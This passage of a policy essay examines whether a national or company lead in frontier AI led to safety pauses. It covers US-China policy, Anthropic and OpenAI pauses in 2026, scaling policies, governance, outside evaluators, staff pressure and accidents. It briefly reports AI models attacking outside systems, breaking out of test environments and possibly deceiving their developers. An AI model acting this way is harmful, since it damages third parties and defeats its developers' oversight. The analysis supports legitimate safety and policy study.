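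The evidence for the second part is much weaker. The federal government has never required American developers to pause training and use the extra time for safety. Anthropic's delay doesn't necessarily use up any of the national lead, because if OpenAI or Google reaches the same level of ability first, the United States stays as far ahead of China as it would have been without the delay. All the leading American companies would have to slow down together to use up that lead.

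### The claim that China is too close

Opponents of such a slowdown often reply that China would catch up. If every American developer lost six weeks of progress while China lost none, the delay would use about 10% of a 14-month lead, 20% of a seven-month lead and 35% of a four-month lead. Even with a four-month lead, the United States would still be about 11 weeks ahead. Amodei wants an extra year or two. Unless China also slowed down, one year would use about 86% of a 14-month lead, and two years would use all of it.

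American politicians have used the race as a reason for speed whether they thought the lead was large or small. If neither a small lead nor a large one can be put at risk, no lead would justify slowing down. In November, Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in chips, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump has said that the United States is leading China and "all others", and he treats that lead as a reason to avoid new rules.

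A more reasonable version of the argument is that a cautious government might want a larger margin than the published estimates suggest it needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing, but it points out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they would count planes or missiles. Spies could also steal a lead. However, the government could respond to this uncertainty by protecting model weights better, which would make both the lead and the models safer.

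Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it into doing so. If they are right, slowing down would be less dangerous than its opponents think. Chinese companies could still catch up for commercial reasons, whatever their government's plans.

### Whether safety policy followed the lead

If a comfortable lead makes a country more careful, American safety policy should have been strongest when the gap with China was largest. The table compares the policy with the size of the gap, which is approximate because nobody has measured it the same way throughout.

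| Period | Gap in released models | Federal safety policy | Chip policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than a year for GPT-4 | Compulsory reporting for very large models; a new safety institute | Stricter |
| Early 2025 | About four months, between OpenAI's preview of o1 and DeepSeek's R1 | End of compulsory reporting | Stricter in April, looser in July |
| Around January 2026 | Seven months on average since 2023 | Voluntary testing | Looser, with sales of the H200 |
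| June to November 2026 | Disputed, but probably months | More voluntary testing; the Accord; the incident channel | Stricter on rented chips |

The first two rows support the argument less than they seem to. Washington imposed its strictest rules when the American lead was more than a year and dropped them when it was about four months, but the change of president explains the repeal much better than the smaller lead does. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1, and the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier.

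The later changes don't fit the argument either, because safety policy became somewhat stronger in 2026, when Axios was describing the gap as closing. Officials were reacting to Mythos and to AI agents that had attacked real computer systems. Four periods are too few to rule out some effect from a larger lead, but elections and accidents clearly had more effect.

The H200 decision is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States must not lose any of its lead. The administration argued that selling American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on them. But it accepted the risk of helping China catch up in return for a quarter of the revenue, while refusing to make American developers slow down for safety.

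## Which institutional conditions turned a lead into safety work

Elections and accidents changed American AI policy more than the size of the country's lead did, and something similar may be true of companies. The table shows which of six conditions were present in each of the main episodes: a rule written in advance about when to stop, an owner or board that could insist on a delay, an outside check, staff pressure, assurance that rivals would slow down too, and a visible accident.

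| Episode | Size of lead | What the leader gave up | Conditions present |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, atomic bombs, 1945–49 | Four years | Nothing in bomb production; some convenience for reactor safety | Civilian control from 1947; pressure from scientists |
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Slight | Nine months of full release | Nonprofit board; outside researchers |
| Google, chatbots, 2020–22 | Months at most in language models | Public release; two valuable researchers | Internal review, which executives controlled |
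| Anthropic, first Claude, 2022–23 | Unknown | About ten months of release | Founders' control |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2022–23 | About 18 months over Google | Six to seven months of release | Nonprofit board; limited outside tests |
| OpenAI, superalignment, 2023–24 | About 18 months, then shrinking | Far less computing power than it had promised | Nonprofit board; pressure from staff |
| United States over China in AI, 2022–26 | Four to 14 months | Nothing that slowed training | Accidents in 2026 |
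| Anthropic, Mythos, April to June 2026 | Weeks or months | About nine weeks of general sales | Outside testers; a safety framework with a weakened duty to stop |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Probably none | Two weeks of some RL; its largest run for longer | Accident; written rule |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | A few months at most | Several weeks of riskier RL | Accident |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Probably none | Six to 11 days of training; one abandoned run | Accident |
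| Anthropic, November 2026 | A few months at most | At least six weeks of pre-training | Pressure from staff; outside evaluators; rival's earlier pauses |

The United States kept making nuclear bombs during its four-year lead, while Anthropic postponed a training run when it was at most a few months ahead. Developers had more reason to stop in 2026 than in 2022, whatever their lead, because the models were far more dangerous. The comparison therefore doesn't show that short leads make developers careful.

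These 12 episodes can't show how much each condition contributes, because they come from only four organisations, and six conditions that may each be present or absent can combine in 64 ways. But a single episode can refute a simple claim. OpenAI slowed its training in the summer of 2026 while it was probably behind, so a company doesn't need a lead to slow down. The American monopoly shows that a lead isn't enough.

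### Profits and accidents at airlines

A lead might encourage safety by making a company profitable enough to afford to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites a related argument that, in a race with no finishing line, the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is.

There are too few frontier AI companies to test this properly, but there have been dozens of airlines. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's operating margin with its accident record the following year, allowing for other differences such as how much it flew. Lower margins were followed by higher accident rates, particularly at the smaller airlines.

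Airlines short of money may have skimped on maintenance or training, although bad management could also have caused both the low profits and the accidents. The effect was stronger among smaller airlines, which suggests that money affects safety most at firms that have little of it. So the study gives more reason to worry about a struggling AI developer than to expect a rich one to be careful.

All these airlines also answered to a federal safety regulator that could ground their aircraft, so Rose measured what profits add to safety when the law already sets a minimum. The AI record doesn't show even that effect, because Google was much richer than OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, but they disclosed pauses and Google did not.

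### Rules written in advance

Deciding early when to stop lets a company consider the question before a launch date is approaching and a rival is close behind. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has since made several changes to its duty to stop.

| Version | Change to the duty to stop |
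|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic will stop training if its safeguards are not ready for a model's abilities |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps the duty, but relies less on fixed tests and allows longer between full assessments |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Leaves sophisticated insiders out of the security standard that the next level of safeguards must meet |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaces the general duty with narrower ones that depend on rivals |
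| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Clarifies that steady overall progress does not count as a dramatic speed-up, however much AI contributes to it |

In one clause of the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic comes close to promising what the argument for a careful leader assumes. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

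A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

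The clause would rarely apply in a close race, because Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no rival was near. If it can't tell how close its rivals are, it has no duty to delay. The clause also limits how much of its lead Anthropic must give up. If Anthropic were 26 weeks ahead and considered any lead over 13 weeks significant, it would have to delay for at most 13 weeks.

A second clause covers the opposite case, in which every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match them, or delay if it can't. The policy leaves the decision to Anthropic in the case between these two, when a close rival is careless. The company promises to "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but that is also when a voluntary pause would be hardest.

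Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for rewriting the policy in February. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available by the time the trials ended. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that later thresholds would require, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

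Competition was another reason. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one company, but Anthropic could have kept a firm commitment to pause for a few weeks whenever it had a real lead.

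Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if rivals ignored similar commitments, but many people had understood the policy as a firm promise to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* was also rather negative at first, though it pointed out that Anthropic was not lowering any of its existing safeguards.

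The old policy did produce some safety work. According to Anthropic, needing to meet its own standard pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. The new policy relies more on public goals. One was to find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as everyone in its public reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met that goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Public goals can evidently lead to safety work, but Anthropic doesn't have to delay anything if it misses one.

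OpenAI's written rule was firmer. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. For cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

By September 1, 2026, OpenAI believed that Astra had reached this level, according to its *Path to Astra*. It had slowed the model's development in August but had not completely stopped it. OpenAI wrote many of its stricter rules in the weeks when it needed them, though it could argue that they were the safeguards its framework required. In the framework, OpenAI had predicted an update before any model became Critical, and on August 18 it was still promising one.

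Even so, this is the best example of a written rule slowing a developer. OpenAI would probably have tightened its security anyway after the July attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI stated that Astra had played no part in that attack, so the rule gave the company a separate reason to slow that model.

OpenAI's framework also has an exception, added in 2025, that lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. These limits are reasonable, but OpenAI's leaders would judge whether the company had met them, and they can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group.

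In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its share listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part was the threshold for highly capable models, whether Anthropic had a duty to delay depended only on its own judgement of how close its rivals were. Amodei nevertheless presented the training delay he announced later that month as voluntary.

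### Ownership and control

An owner that doesn't depend on profits could insist on a delay when executives won't. OpenAI's nonprofit had this power over the company from the start, but the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 raised doubts about whether the board could use it.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, whose approval OpenAI needed, set out further conditions in a statement. The directors must consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, and a committee of the foundation can stop a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

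This gives the committee a clearer power over releases than the old board ever used. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at first, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree. The statement also describes a power to halt releases, but a company can stay ahead by training and using a model it never releases.

Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would gain the right to elect a majority of the company's directors, but this is a slow way to influence a decision that executives may make in a week.

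The trust has more direct powers under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since April 2026, it has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Normally, the chief executive and another company officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead, and tell the board and the trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. A veto is sensible there because any company in a race could use the same argument.

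Google DeepMind has no comparable outside owner. Its founders tried to get one and failed, so Google's executives make the decisions. A parent company with other sources of income could in principle be more patient than a start-up, but in 2022 Google also had a search business to protect.

None of these structures is publicly known to have forced a developer to delay a model. Executives may avoid some risky launches because they expect a veto, and outsiders would not hear about these decisions. But the only board that publicly confronted a chief executive lost within five days. Google's internal reviewers did help keep chatbots from the public for years, until executives told them to hurry.

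The November delay suggests that founder control may also help turn a lead into safety work. Anthropic's founders hold just over half the votes, so Amodei could announce the delay soon after the share sale without worrying that investors would remove him. But founder control makes a company's conduct depend more on what its founders want, and the law can't require them to want caution. The same control would protect a founder who wanted to go faster. Elon Musk controls xAI, which failed the 2026 AI Safety Index.

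### Outside checks

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with lasting, employee-like access who check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with some by November. They can examine training methods as well as finished models, which matters because most of the summer's accidents happened in training or testing.

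Karpf doubts that placing evaluators inside AI companies can work without the government. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit them because the law requires it. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn may eventually apply for a job at the company. Karpf thinks the closer comparison is with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He also cites a critic who argues that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

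These are good reasons not to treat an evaluator as a regulator. But METR and Redwood Research published flaws in OpenAI's systems in October 2026, so outsiders without legal power do sometimes speak publicly. If rivals trust an evaluator's reports, each can also more easily believe that the others have slowed down, and an evaluator needs access for that more than authority.

Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports address part of Karpf's objection. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. But a full review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, and by then executives have already approved the report.

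California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which could turn a voluntary rule about when to stop into a legal duty. A company can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

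Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law may not cover everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The lawsuit and bad publicity that would come with a fine may matter more than the fine itself.

The European Union can do more. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a full year, 3% of it would be about $2 billion.

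These powers took effect in the middle of the summer's accidents, so they could have influenced the pauses, but neither company gave the law as a reason. The Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, Reuters reported that month, citing Bloomberg. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the accidents, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, Europe could keep a dangerous model off the market while its developer kept using it.

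Liability, the duty to pay for harm, could encourage caution without anyone having to approve a model. Askell and colleagues list liability, market forces and regulation among the usual reasons for companies to make safe products. All three may be weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

A company can't pay out more than it has, so a richer one has more to lose from a lawsuit, which supports the argument for a comfortable leader. But if a catastrophe did $5 trillion of damage, even a company worth $1 trillion could pay only a fifth of it. For the worst disasters, the threat of a lawsuit is too small whichever company is in the lead.

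### Pressure from staff

Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, and a company that loses many of them loses part of its lead. This gives them power over the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, which helped to defeat the board. But they used their power to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed partly because it doubted his honesty about safety. Many also had shares whose value depended on the company's success.

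Staff have had less success pushing for caution. Protests at Google in 2018 led to its AI principles and its review process, which executives later weakened. The resignations at OpenAI in 2020 and 2024 attracted attention but caused no known delay. They may even have made later caution less likely, since people who leave over safety can no longer argue for it inside the company. Those who left in 2020 founded a company that has since paused its own training, but it also became another competitor.

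The best evidence that staff pressure can lead to safety work is Anthropic's November delay, which came within a week of the Axios report on employees' fears. The company may have decided to delay before the report came out. Still, its employees could see the problem directly and were hard to replace.

Employees need information before they can apply pressure. Anthropic used to share complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised complete copies to at least 200 people and copies with minimal cuts to the rest. Anthropic said it made the change to protect sensitive information as it grew. That's a good reason, but the change means fewer people can check whether the company has left out something important.

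Whistleblowers have more protection than in 2024, when OpenAI's departing staff risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. Anthropic now lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. SB 53 bans retaliation against some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. An engineer who notices a problem in another team's training run may have less protection, and neither Anthropic's rules nor SB 53 helps anyone stop the run.

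### Assurance that rivals will slow down

A leading developer that slows down keeps its lead over any rival that slows down equally. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help competitors cooperate: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a company that cooperates when its rivals don't, small rewards for cheating, and a shared disaster if everyone races. The accidents of 2026 made the shared danger easier to see but did much less to build trust.

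None of the leaders in the table waited for a firm promise from its rivals before slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic paused around the same time in the summer, but each was dealing with its own accidents. In November, Anthropic knew that OpenAI had paused twice, which may have made its own delay easier, but OpenAI had promised nothing about the winter and Google was releasing models quickly. Companies can therefore take short pauses without assurance from rivals, but longer pauses are harder to judge because no company has tried one.

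Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a way to start a pause without an agreement. One company stops its frontier training, defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves people to alignment and products. If others don't follow, it resumes training. A company 13 weeks ahead that paused for four weeks would lose at most 31% of its lead and would learn something about its rivals.

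A more common proposal is for a company to promise to pause only if others do. Irving doubts that this is much easier, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which he thinks companies rarely do. The nuclear talks of 1946 partly support his view, since neither government trusted the other enough to go first.

A country with a long enough lead might not need assurance. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can limit the computing power companies use for research without losing its lead, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage would last for years and still let Americans use AI more widely.

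Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. Much of the disagreement depends on how long alignment will take. An existing lead might provide much of the time needed if alignment takes a year, but only an agreement can provide a decade.

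### Accidents

Three of the four training pauses of 2026 followed accidents at the company that paused. The companies responded within days or weeks, but no company is known to have paused training during earlier leads of months or years.

Being ahead does not explain three of the four pauses well. OpenAI paused twice while it was probably second, and Anthropic's August pause followed its own accidents. A lead better explains the November delay, which was the longest and was not prompted by an accident. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new advanced models. But the November delay came after a summer of accidents, and the company might not have made the same decision a year earlier with the same lead.

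Accidents therefore explain more of the 2026 pauses than leads do, especially their timing. The two causes are hard to separate completely because the developers with the most capable models are likely to be the first whose models can break out of a test environment. Being near the front may cause a pause mainly by exposing a company to accidents sooner.

An accident isn't always enough to make a leading developer turn to safety work. OpenAI launched GPT-4 only a month after Microsoft had to restrict its Bing chatbot, which had only embarrassed the company. In 2026, models attacked outside systems during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own research, so the two companies couldn't safely continue some of that research until they had fixed the problem.

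Most of the work during the pauses that accidents prompted went into isolation and monitoring, because those had just failed. That was sensible, but models that deceive their developers without breaking into anything may cause no visible accident until much later. A company that waits for an accident before slowing down could miss the period when a few months of alignment research would help most.
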